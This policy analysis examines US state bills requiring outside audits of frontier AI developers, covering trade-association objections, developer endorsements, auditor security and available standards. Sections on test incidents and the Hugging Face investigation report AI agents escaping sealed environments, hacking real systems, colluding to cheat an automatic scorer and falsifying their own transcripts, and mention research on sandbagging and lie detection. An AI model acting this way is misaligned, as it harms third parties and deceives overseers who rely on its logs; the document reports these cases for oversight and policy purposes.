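The associations' joint position is clearest in their campaign against New York's RAISE Act. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CCIA, BSA and SIIA signed the letter in R Street's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The think tanks R Street Institute and TechFreedom also signed, as did Engine, which represents startups. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) dates the letter 12 May 2025.

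The coalition made the following objections:

- **Audits:** Yearly independent audits would add delay and cost, and small developers would find them hardest to afford.
- **Advance duties:** The bill would impose a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". Developers improve models through rapid testing, the groups wrote, and technical progress could make fixed documentation rules obsolete.
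- **Liability for misuse:** Developers would answer for harm that other people caused with their models, even through applications that the developer had not built. The groups compared this to holding a car maker responsible for every accident.
- **Penalties:** The bill tied fines to a company's spending on computing and to its number of staff, so it would penalise investment in research.

They also complained that New York's bill would regulate developers "irrespective of their physical location". A year later NetChoice warned that Illinois's bill would drive developers into other states. The bills differ, but a law that applies to companies wherever they are gives them little reason to move.

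The bill contained the audit clause when the coalition attacked it in May 2025, but by October, while the bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, CCIA reported that it required no third-party audits. The legislature probably removed the clause before the final vote, since it had finished with the text by 13 June, when CCIA asked Hochul for a veto. The NYU centre's account, in which New York passed the requirement and then negotiated it away, therefore seems to have the order slightly wrong.

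In October, after the audits had been removed, CCIA still objected that developers would have to build safeguards against "unreasonable risks of critical harm" without any criteria for an adequate safeguard. It also objected to penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it warned that some legislators wanted to put audits back. CCIA noted that the European Union's code of practice lets developers choose internal assessments over external ones, so a New York mandate would go further than the European code.

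After Hochul signed the Act, CCIA (2026) returned to liability in a January letter to a New York Senate committee. It wrote that if a mechanic modified a car's engine and made it explode, the mechanic would be liable and the engine maker would not. This comparison is better than the coalition's because it concerns a third party who changes the product, but it does not cover a user who asks for and gets help with a weapon from an unmodified model. In that case the developer had some control because it chose what the model would refuse.

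In these letters, "liability" partly means civil penalties. CCIA describes the bill as requiring developers to guard against misuse before releasing a model and fining those that don't. New York later amended the Act, and its maximum penalties are now the same as in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine described the amended version as sharing a template with the California and Illinois laws.

| Bill | Outside audits | Main safety duty | Result |
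|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Yearly, from 2026 | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | In a draft, from 2030; removed | Publish and follow own framework | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | In the May 2025 text; removed | Safeguards against unreasonable risk, until the amendments | Law, then amended |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly, from 2028 | Publish and follow own framework | Law |

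### What would the groups accept instead?

The associations opposed safety duties before release, penalties, and responsibility for misuse, and CCIA kept opposing the New York bill after its audit requirement was removed. Their alternative was to enforce existing law, let practitioners develop best practices, and pass one national law for frontier models.

CCIA made the fullest case for relying on existing law in its January letter. It argued that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and product liability laws already apply to AI, so legislators should act only on clearly defined gaps "where demonstrable harms are not yet addressed". That test is sensible for biased hiring software or misleading advertising, where regulators can point to victims, but it works badly for catastrophic risk, because the first demonstrable harm could be the disaster the law was supposed to prevent.

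The associations also disagree about which existing laws should apply. CCIA counted product liability among the protections that make new AI laws less necessary. BSA's Pensyl called it a poor fit for AI, because a manufacturer can be liable even after taking every reasonable precaution, and because the harm often depends on how a customer uses the system.

CCIA warned against writing technical rules into law too early. It argued that detailed rules on two-factor authentication, which confirms a login with a second step such as a code, might have blocked passkeys, a newer method that replaces the password. The same worry led the 2025 coalition to criticise fixed documentation rules, yet in 2026 NetChoice objected that Illinois had left the audit method undefined. The positions are compatible if practitioners should write standards before governments adopt them. On that view, SB 315 has the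 order wrong, although it does let each developer write and update its own safety framework.

BSA accepts more regulation than the other associations. Pensyl supported laws that would require risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. She also saw merit in a general duty of reasonable care, especially when the law lists actions that satisfy it, which combines standards with liability. She wanted only the attorney general to enforce AI laws, which is close to what Illinois chose. BSA disagrees with Illinois mainly over audits and over whether a state should regulate frontier models at all. Pensyl considered regulating those models a matter of national security for Congress.

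The groups also differed in their advice to study audits first. NetChoice told Illinois that an audit duty should take effect only after an independent study and the development of the missing standards. CCIA recommended Virginia and Connecticut as models. But in March, NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Connecticut SB 5* (2026) had opposed the bill that CCIA would later cite, arguing that existing state laws already covered AI risks and that only the bill's educational provisions should go ahead. The bill may have changed before it passed.

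### Who belongs to the associations?

Several companies that may need an audit in Illinois belong to associations that criticised audits. A brief that CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress filed together in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon lists Meta, Google's YouTube and Etsy as NetChoice members (CCIA, 2023). The three associations were therefore working together by 2023, before the AI bills.

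TechNet lists Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, and Amazon's chief legal officer, David Zapolsky, on its executive council. The council also includes executives from the software companies Intuit and Box, the Nasdaq stock exchange and a venture capital firm. CCIA describes its membership as a broad cross-section of communications and technology firms that employ more than 1.6 million people. Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook have been members.

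BSA's members include the AI developers OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, as well as EY, one of the four largest accounting networks. The Illinois bill's House sponsor had pointed to large international accounting firms as potential auditors, so EY could sell the kind of audit that its trade association considers immature.

The Consumer Technology Association has more than 1,200 member companies, 80 per cent of them small businesses or early-stage companies. Most are too small to meet the revenue threshold for an audit, but many probably build products on models from companies that do.

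Chamber of Progress calls itself a centre-left policy coalition and refers to its corporate funders as partners. According to its profile in National Law Review, *Chamber of Progress*, the partners have no vote or veto over its positions, and it will "remain true to our stated principles even when our partners disagree". Its founders included Amazon, Facebook and Google, according to *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023), a report by Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Chamber of Progress does not disclose how much each partner gives.

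Membership lists do not show who pays most or who approves a letter. The Tech Oversight Project found that Amazon supported nearly 600 groups in 2022 and gave TechNet at least $10,000. That amount would not buy much influence by itself. NetChoice ended both of its Illinois letters with a note that its views do not necessarily represent those of its members.

### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic back the bill?

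OpenAI gave uniformity as its reason. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, said the state laws were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach" (Beecher Local, *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements the same day the House passed SB 315.

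This reason explains OpenAI's support for most of the bill better than its support for audits, which California and New York do not require. Kudon criticized the audit clause for breaking the principle of three states following the same framework in the first year of such laws. OpenAI may have accepted the extra duty in exchange for a nearly uniform rule.

Anthropic's reason was more directly about the audits. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, praised the bill's "enforceable accountability". Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, listed Anthropic among those whose concerns led to amendments, along with Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. Those amendments set many of the terms of the audit, and Anthropic had less reason to fear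 terms it had helped to negotiate.

Both companies may also have had commercial motives. They already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law would force competitors to do some of the same. An audit would probably cost little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and supporting a modest law can help prevent a stricter one, such as SB 3261. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed SB 315 but worried that such modest rules might get "locked in as the long-term norm".

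OpenAI's change of position since 2024 fits this reading. It opposed SB 1047, which required yearly audits and imposed a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, but supported SB 315, which kept the audits without the general duty. The political climate also changed in those two years, so the comparison can't show which change caused the shift, but audits alone were evidently not enough to make OpenAI oppose a bill.

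The two endorsements weaken NetChoice's claim that compliance is impossible, because companies that could owe millions of dollars for failing to have a proper audit would be unlikely to support a requirement they did not expect to meet. The endorsements do not show that good auditors or agreed methods exist, since a company may be confident of hiring an acceptable auditor without knowing whether the audit will be very useful.

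### Do the associations speak for silent members?

Critics of the industry argue that companies use trade associations to oppose popular laws without doing so under their own names. The Tech Oversight Project cited *Wired*'s description of TechNet as a "political shield" for its members. In Accountable Tech's *The Two Faces of Big Tech*, another campaign group accused Apple, Google, Meta and others of using NetChoice to advance legal theories they would not want to defend directly.

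The argument that companies lobby through associations to protect their reputations is plausible for SB 315. The bill passed the House with no opposing votes, so a company that fought it openly would have risked its reputation for little gain. The audit clause could apply to both Google and Meta, and both have ties to associations that opposed it. The associations' letters focus on startups, although the clause exempts them, perhaps to make a large company's objection seem more sympathetic.

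However, the campaign groups' evidence concerns antitrust policy and lawsuits. It does not show that any company asked for the Illinois letters, and membership alone cannot prove that one did.

The other explanation is that the associations represent companies whose interests differ from those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most members of the Consumer Technology Association are small firms that depend on other companies' models and may fear higher prices or later extensions of the law. A company that publishes its model weights, as Meta has done, has particular reason to worry about responsibility for modified versions, because it cannot see how others use copies on their own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models through services they control, so they can monitor use and cut off a customer.

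This explanation accounts well for the arguments about modified models and misuse by others. It accounts less well for the argument against audits, because very few members would ever pay for one. The Massachusetts proposal helps explain that argument, since it shows that an association could reasonably treat the Illinois clause as a precedent and oppose it on behalf of members the clause did not yet affect.

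Companies also stay in associations they disagree with. In Sustainable Views' *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (2024), a former sustainability chief at a technology company said that a business group's work on cyber security, data privacy and tax could outweigh a disagreement over climate policy. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability called this a "cop-out", because associations depend on company fees and members can tell them to stop. OpenAI is in a similar position as a member of BSA, although BSA's criticism predates the Illinois audit clause.

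The associations could therefore be serving silent members on one point and small firms on another. Neither possibility affects whether their factual claims are correct, including those about the number of competent auditors. Both affect how much weight legislators should give to a claim such as "the industry opposes audits". At least two of the largest developers publicly supported SB 315, and the clearest evidence of any other member's position would be its own statement on the audit clause.

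## Could an outside audit expose sensitive systems?

Chamber of Progress raised a security objection that does not appear in the other associations' Illinois letters. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, said the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He did not say which systems he meant. An auditor who reads a test log in the developer's office poses a much smaller security risk than one who takes away a copy of the model.

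### What would an auditor need to see?

The table runs roughly from the least sensitive material to the most sensitive.

| What the auditor sees | What could leak | Who could use it, and how | Does an Illinois audit need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Only the passages that the developer redacted | Rivals could learn trade secrets, and attackers could learn about defences | Yes, in unredacted form |
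| Internal records and logs | Test results, release plans, security weaknesses, dangerous answers from tests | Rivals could copy methods, and attackers could exploit weaknesses | Yes, as the main evidence |
| Staff interviews | Unwritten plans, private doubts about safety | Rivals could learn strategy, and managers could punish candid staff | Usually |
| Ordinary use of the model | Its answers and, with enough queries, some of its abilities | Rivals could train their own models on the answers | Seldom |
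| The model's internal workings | Details of its design, ways around its safeguards | Rivals could copy the design, and criminals could get past the safeguards | Almost never |
| Model weights | The complete model | A rival or hostile government could run it and strip out the safeguards | No |

Some internal records are almost as dangerous as a model's weights. A developer may test whether a model can help with biological weapons with its safeguards off, and the transcripts could contain the answers those safeguards are meant to block. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes two tiers of access for this reason. General auditors would read policies, governance documents, and personnel and finance records. Only technical specialists would see weights, dangerous capability tests and investigations of security incidents, in rooms with no outside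 network connection.

An Illinois auditor could not avoid the restricted records entirely. A frontier AI framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights, so an auditor who checks that part will learn how the defences work. But the auditor can often work from a small part of the records. For example, a dated list of tests and the launch approval would show whether a developer skipped a promised bioweapons test, without anyone opening a transcript. Checking that staff scored a test honestly would be more intrusive, because the auditor might have to read a sample of the answers.

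The Act entitles auditors to "materials" and does not mention interviews. It would be hard to assess whether senior staff have real power over safety without talking to any of them.

Ordinary use carries some risk too, since outsiders have extracted training data and copied models' abilities just by sending queries. Every customer of a released model poses that risk, so one auditor adds little to it. An unreleased model is more sensitive. The Illinois General Assembly made early access easier by providing that sharing a model mainly for research or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it and so does not trigger a transparency report.

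An outsider can review a developer's claims about risk without access to the model weights. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and examines such claims, did this for Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and an internal critique of it, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. An Illinois audit would rely on similar evidence, plus more records of what staff did.

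### Does deeper access make a better audit?

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs, was not enough for a rigorous audit. Researchers could test deeper access on models with published weights, where it proved the most useful kind of access for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* noted that no outside evaluator had yet piloted this deeper access on a closed model.

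Newer research suggests that the value of access depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, how much of a model it could see and how many queries it could make.

One task was to estimate how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. With a reasonably large network, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Another task simulated a dishonest developer that reported the model's answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. To do better, it had to see more of how the model reached its answers.

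The last task was to spot lies told by four large language models, scored so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 3,000 conversations and no view of the models' internals averaged 0.90. Auditors who could see one internal layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. However, auditors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on.

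These simulations did not involve checking a company's records, and the first two tasks used small artificial models. The dishonest developer is still relevant to Illinois, because an auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to hand over may not notice a substitution. For a compliance audit, the remedy is access to original records, such as automatic logs of when each test ran, instead of summaries staff prepared for the auditor. Goyal and colleagues also suggest that an auditor who cannot see a model's internals could sometimes compensate with more data or computing power. Companies could therefore protect their most sensitive systems and still allow a useful audit, at least for some questions.

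*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more ambitious audit that would verify developers' claims about how safe their systems are. Auditors would have generous black-box access at a minimum, and would probably need weights, internal data or permission to modify a model to offer greater assurance. The paper acknowledges that such access could expose companies to leaks, theft or sabotage. Kovacevich's objection is much stronger against this proposal than against the Illinois audit.

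### Tests that reached real systems

The best evidence that outside partners can cause harm comes from security tests. In July 2026 Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, told OpenAI that some of OpenAI's models had reached the public internet during an exercise meant to be sealed off. One of them broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) attributed the incident to a misconfigured test environment. By early August Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data, though it was still investigating.

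Models from Meta and Google also entered other companies' systems during tests with Irregular, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its partner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic traced three of its own incidents to a third party's misconfigured environment. The developers have an interest in blaming someone else, but Irregular itself reported the problem to OpenAI.

The incidents happened during evaluations in which testers had deliberately turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do. A compliance audit does not have to involve running a model. The incidents harmed the website owners, and OpenAI's account describes no theft of its own secrets. They therefore provide little evidence about whether an auditor would leak documents.

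They do show that a specialist firm can make a basic mistake with a dangerous system. But keeping the work in-house would not have removed that risk. The same month, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also identified 19 events in which models exceeded their permitted limits after it deliberately gave them internet access. Two of those events involved an OpenAI model.

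### Attacks on an outside evaluator

Evaluators can also be hacked. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole an access key from a cloud computer that one of its researchers had set up personally, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of access to publicly available models. The researcher had no access to sensitive information. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's systems for weaknesses. A bug had left some sensitive model outputs exposed, though METR believes the attackers never found them.

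METR investigated these incidents itself with help from a security consultant, and several AI companies suggested minor wording changes before it published its account. According to METR, no developer lost a secret. But the May incident was a near miss, which happened because METR had accidentally put sensitive data into a database meant for harmless material.

In February, METR had described its confidentiality precautions, including background checks, mock questioning of new staff, codenames for unreleased models and limits on who could see each model's answers. The March theft happened on a computer outside METR's infrastructure, where many of those precautions would not have applied. A legislature that asks only whether an auditor has a security policy could miss this kind of problem.

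Employees are another possible route for leaks. OpenAI fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Firms have legitimate reasons to control such conversations, but if employees think talking to an auditor could get them fired, the auditor may never hear about a broken promise.

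### Safeguards and their costs

On-site review is the simplest safeguard, and Illinois allows developers to require it. If documents never leave the building, an attacker who breaks into the auditor's network cannot steal them from there. Developers can also give auditors monitored computers and prevent them from exporting data. Such rules would have made METR's March incident much less likely.

But tight restrictions can weaken an investigation. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues describe. The researchers had AI agents do much of the reading, and one researcher called the agents' work "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent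 at all* (2026). An annual audit would need more time, though its questions are simpler.

Staged access limits what any one person can reveal. An accounting firm could put most of its staff on governance records and let only a few biologists read weapons tests. A developer could also divide the work between two firms so that neither sees everything, but each would then be less likely to notice a problem that involves both parts of the work.

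Confidentiality duties and vetting matter more when the auditor also works for competitors. AI companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The ban would protect secrets, but it could make auditors hard to find when few firms are qualified. A narrower rule could apply to the individuals on each audit instead of the whole firm.

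Redaction keeps sensitive information out of published documents, but companies and evaluators often disagree about what to redact. Reuters reported that outsiders may need the same information to judge a model's risk that a developer regards as crucial intellectual property. The Illinois Act gives the auditor no express right to dispute the developer's redactions in public.

The Act has a bigger gap in its rules for auditors. It lets developers impose security rules on auditors, but it sets no minimum standard for an auditor's own security and does not require auditors to tell the state if they lose confidential material. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury or leads to a catastrophe as the Act defines it.

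### What the promised evaluators have received

Some developers now give outsiders far more access than Illinois requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same commitment. Such "embedded evaluators" work inside the developer for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside.

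Reuters' sources said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work. OpenAI followed with four pilots on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

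| Developer | Evaluator | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with company computers, offices and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
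| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Needs OpenAI to confirm information from staff conversations, or independent proof, before publishing it |
| OpenAI | METR | Model versions, test records and monitoring data from one large training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce, an AI research non-profit | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
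| OpenAI | Goodfire, an AI research company | Analyses models' internal workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's terms come closer to the original promise. According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic has also created access tiers, in which newer partners see less and need permission to publish.

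OpenAI's evaluators get access to some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and training data. But they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not already approved. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes outside researchers who consider this far short of what Altman promised. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations.

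Apollo won the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Illinois already requires audit reports to disclose some of the same information.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is the main task of an Illinois audit. Evaluators could find a new kind of deception in a model without anyone outside OpenAI knowing whether the company had kept its published commitments.

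### Does voluntary access weaken the objection?

The pilots make it hard to argue that outside access is unacceptable in principle. OpenAI is letting outsiders see unreleased models and source code, which an Illinois auditor would rarely need to see. Google and Meta have ties to associations that opposed the Illinois audits, yet both took part, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, in an early 2026 exercise that assessed the risks of AI agents inside developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise.

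Outside access can also make systems more secure. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. METR says both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A compliance audit is less likely to find a technical flaw, but it could reveal that staff had never installed a protection the developer claimed to have.

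The associations can fairly reply that a voluntary pilot is different from a legal duty. In a pilot, a developer can choose an evaluator it already trusts, exclude its model architecture, and end the arrangement if something goes wrong. Under the Illinois Act, a developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary each year or risk a penalty. But the developer still chooses the auditor and sets the security rules, so the Act doesn't force it to hire an unfamiliar auditor with poor security.

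Kovacevich's strongest objection is that the auditors would be "untested." Anthropic starts new evaluators with narrow assignments and may expand their access later, but Illinois makes no allowance for an auditor's first year. A developer that hires a firm new to AI would have to show it security records immediately. It could reduce the risk by giving the firm a small trial assignment in 2027, before the first mandatory audit.

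Legislators could also address most of the remaining risk by requiring auditors to pass an independent security test before they see restricted records and to report any breach to the state. Developers already have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the same deadline could apply to an auditor that loses a developer's documents.

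## Are there qualified auditors and agreed standards for frontier AI safety?

An Illinois auditor must be able to check a large company's conduct against its written commitments and understand frontier models well enough to notice misleading evidence. Accounting firms can do the checking, and a few small research bodies understand the models. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, told WIRED that people broadly expected developers to use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. He thought developers might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI.

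### Accounting firms

The four firms employ about 1.5 million people worldwide. They audit financial statements, provide consulting, and report on matters such as data security. Much of an Illinois audit would be familiar work, such as finding out who approved a launch or checking that a document existed on the date it bears.

Accountants have much less experience with frontier AI safety than with financial auditing. Suppose a developer's records show that a model scored reassuringly low on a bioweapons test. An accountant might confirm that the test took place before release but not notice that the testers had left the model's safeguards on. The score would then show how often the model refused to help, but very little about what it could do for someone who got around the safeguards.

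The Act calls for experience working with such specialists, so a firm that hires its first AI safety experts at the end of 2027 may have little of it.

Large professional firms can buy this expertise. The consulting company Accenture owns Faculty, a specialist AI business, and Anthropic is paying Faculty's staff to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values, according to CNBC. Faculty would therefore be a poor choice to audit Anthropic, since it could be reviewing its own tests. The Act's ban on financial interests may not prevent Faculty from auditing Anthropic.

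### Research bodies

METR has the longest relevant record in the Forum, having piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donors fund its work. It does not accept payment for assessing frontier models, although it accepts free access and computing credits from the developers. CNBC reported that by August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

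METR is short of staff rather than money. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them, more than a tenth, now work inside Anthropic. It also has two assessments to run at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. To add several full compliance audits a year, it would have to hire more people or drop other work.

Transluce's review of OpenAI's behaviour tests is good preparation for judging whether a developer's test results are credible, but less useful for tracing approvals through a company's records.

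In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described the organisation he co-founded as a think tank trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". It had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers. AVERI could help write an audit method, but it is not really in the business of auditing and would be a surprising choice to carry out the audits.

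Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which also specializes in measurement, builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks. It grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million in new funding in August.

Illinois doesn't need many auditors. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. Even if ten developers met the Act's thresholds, there would be ten audits a year. The guidelines described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) call for experts in privacy, mental health, bias, cybersecurity and physical safety, but the Illinois audit covers only catastrophic risk, so a narrower team could do it.

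Auditors' independence may be harder to secure than staff. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs developers to give it access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A legal duty to hire an auditor every year would ease this pressure a little, but the developer could still switch to a different one.

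### What the Hugging Face investigation showed

The best-documented recent example of outside review is the investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR carried it out and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

They quickly established that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They wanted to cheat it because many of them had been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

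The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. The investigators saw only small-scale falsification, but an auditor who treats automatic logs as the most reliable evidence would still need to ask whether the model could have altered them.

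The investigators also had trouble getting complete evidence. They planned a two-day visit to OpenAI at the end of July. They returned in early August to ask how OpenAI had compiled the data, and again in mid-August after pointing out that the set of transcripts was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them a fuller set, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing from what they received.

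This was not an audit, and the differences are substantial:

| | Hugging Face investigation | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the agents do, and why? | Did the developer substantially comply with Section 10? |
| Yardstick | None | The developer's framework and the duties in the Act |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, with dates chosen by OpenAI | Set by the Act |
| Right to evidence | None; OpenAI cooperated voluntarily | All materials reasonably necessary |
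| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing credits | The developer pays the auditor |
| Conclusion | An account of events, with stated limitations | A finding on compliance, signed by the lead auditor |

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

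The investigation is good evidence against Bos's phrase "non-existent auditors", because three outsiders reconstructed a very complicated event within weeks. It is also evidence that they had to work out their method as they went along. They discovered on a second visit that some records were missing, whereas an experienced audit team would normally start with a procedure for checking that it had all the relevant records.

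### Which documents could serve as standards?

Accountants already have rules for work outside finance. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements, covers planning, evidence, the use of outside experts and the wording of conclusions. The American accounting profession has comparable rules. An auditor could reasonably cite these rules to satisfy the Illinois requirement of "generally accepted auditing standards", so NetChoice's claim that audits have no standards at all is too strong.

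Under ISAE 3000, the auditor needs suitable criteria, which must be clear enough for different practitioners to apply in much the same way. A framework that promises only that the company "may" consult experts would probably be too vague. The auditor should then decline to give a conclusion on that promise, which would press the developer to write a better one. But if the auditor did this for most of the framework, the developer might not have the audit that the Act requires.

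AI-specific documents fall into three groups: standards for managing AI within a company, general risk guidance, and texts about frontier models.

| Document | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How a company should manage AI, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | Which risks are acceptable, and which tests to run on a frontier model |
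| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | The competence and conduct of bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 | How to audit a frontier AI framework |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary steps for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk | How much risk to tolerate |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Safety frameworks, risk assessments, reports to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluation | The level of risk that counts as acceptable, which each developer defines |
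| *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) | Principles for auditors and four levels of confidence in an audit | The safety standards to audit against, and workable methods for the top two levels |

ISO/IEC 42001 comes from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. If a developer promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons, an auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 could check whether someone was responsible for the test, and whether managers noticed and dealt with a missed one. The standard does not include instructions for running the test.

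Firms already certify companies against this standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 contradicts CCIA's claim to Pritzker that there were no "broadly recognized certification standards" for bodies seeking to perform AI compliance audits. CCIA's point still holds in a narrower sense, because a certificate for sound AI management does not show whether a developer kept the promises in its frontier framework.

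The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is even more flexible. A developer could use it to organise its thinking about biological risk and come to almost any conclusion about how much is tolerable. NIST also proposed a standard for AI testing, but its *Proposed Zero Draft* describes an overarching framework without detailed methods, because testing practice is changing so quickly. Another NIST programme, covered in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, offers independent evaluations on test data that the developers have not seen.

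Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, its work with the UK's AI Security Institute uncovered safety problems that developers then fixed. Governments are also trying to make such testing more consistent. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the US, published best practices for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). CAISI's tests and the network's guidance help people measure models, but neither provides a procedure for auditing a company's compliance.

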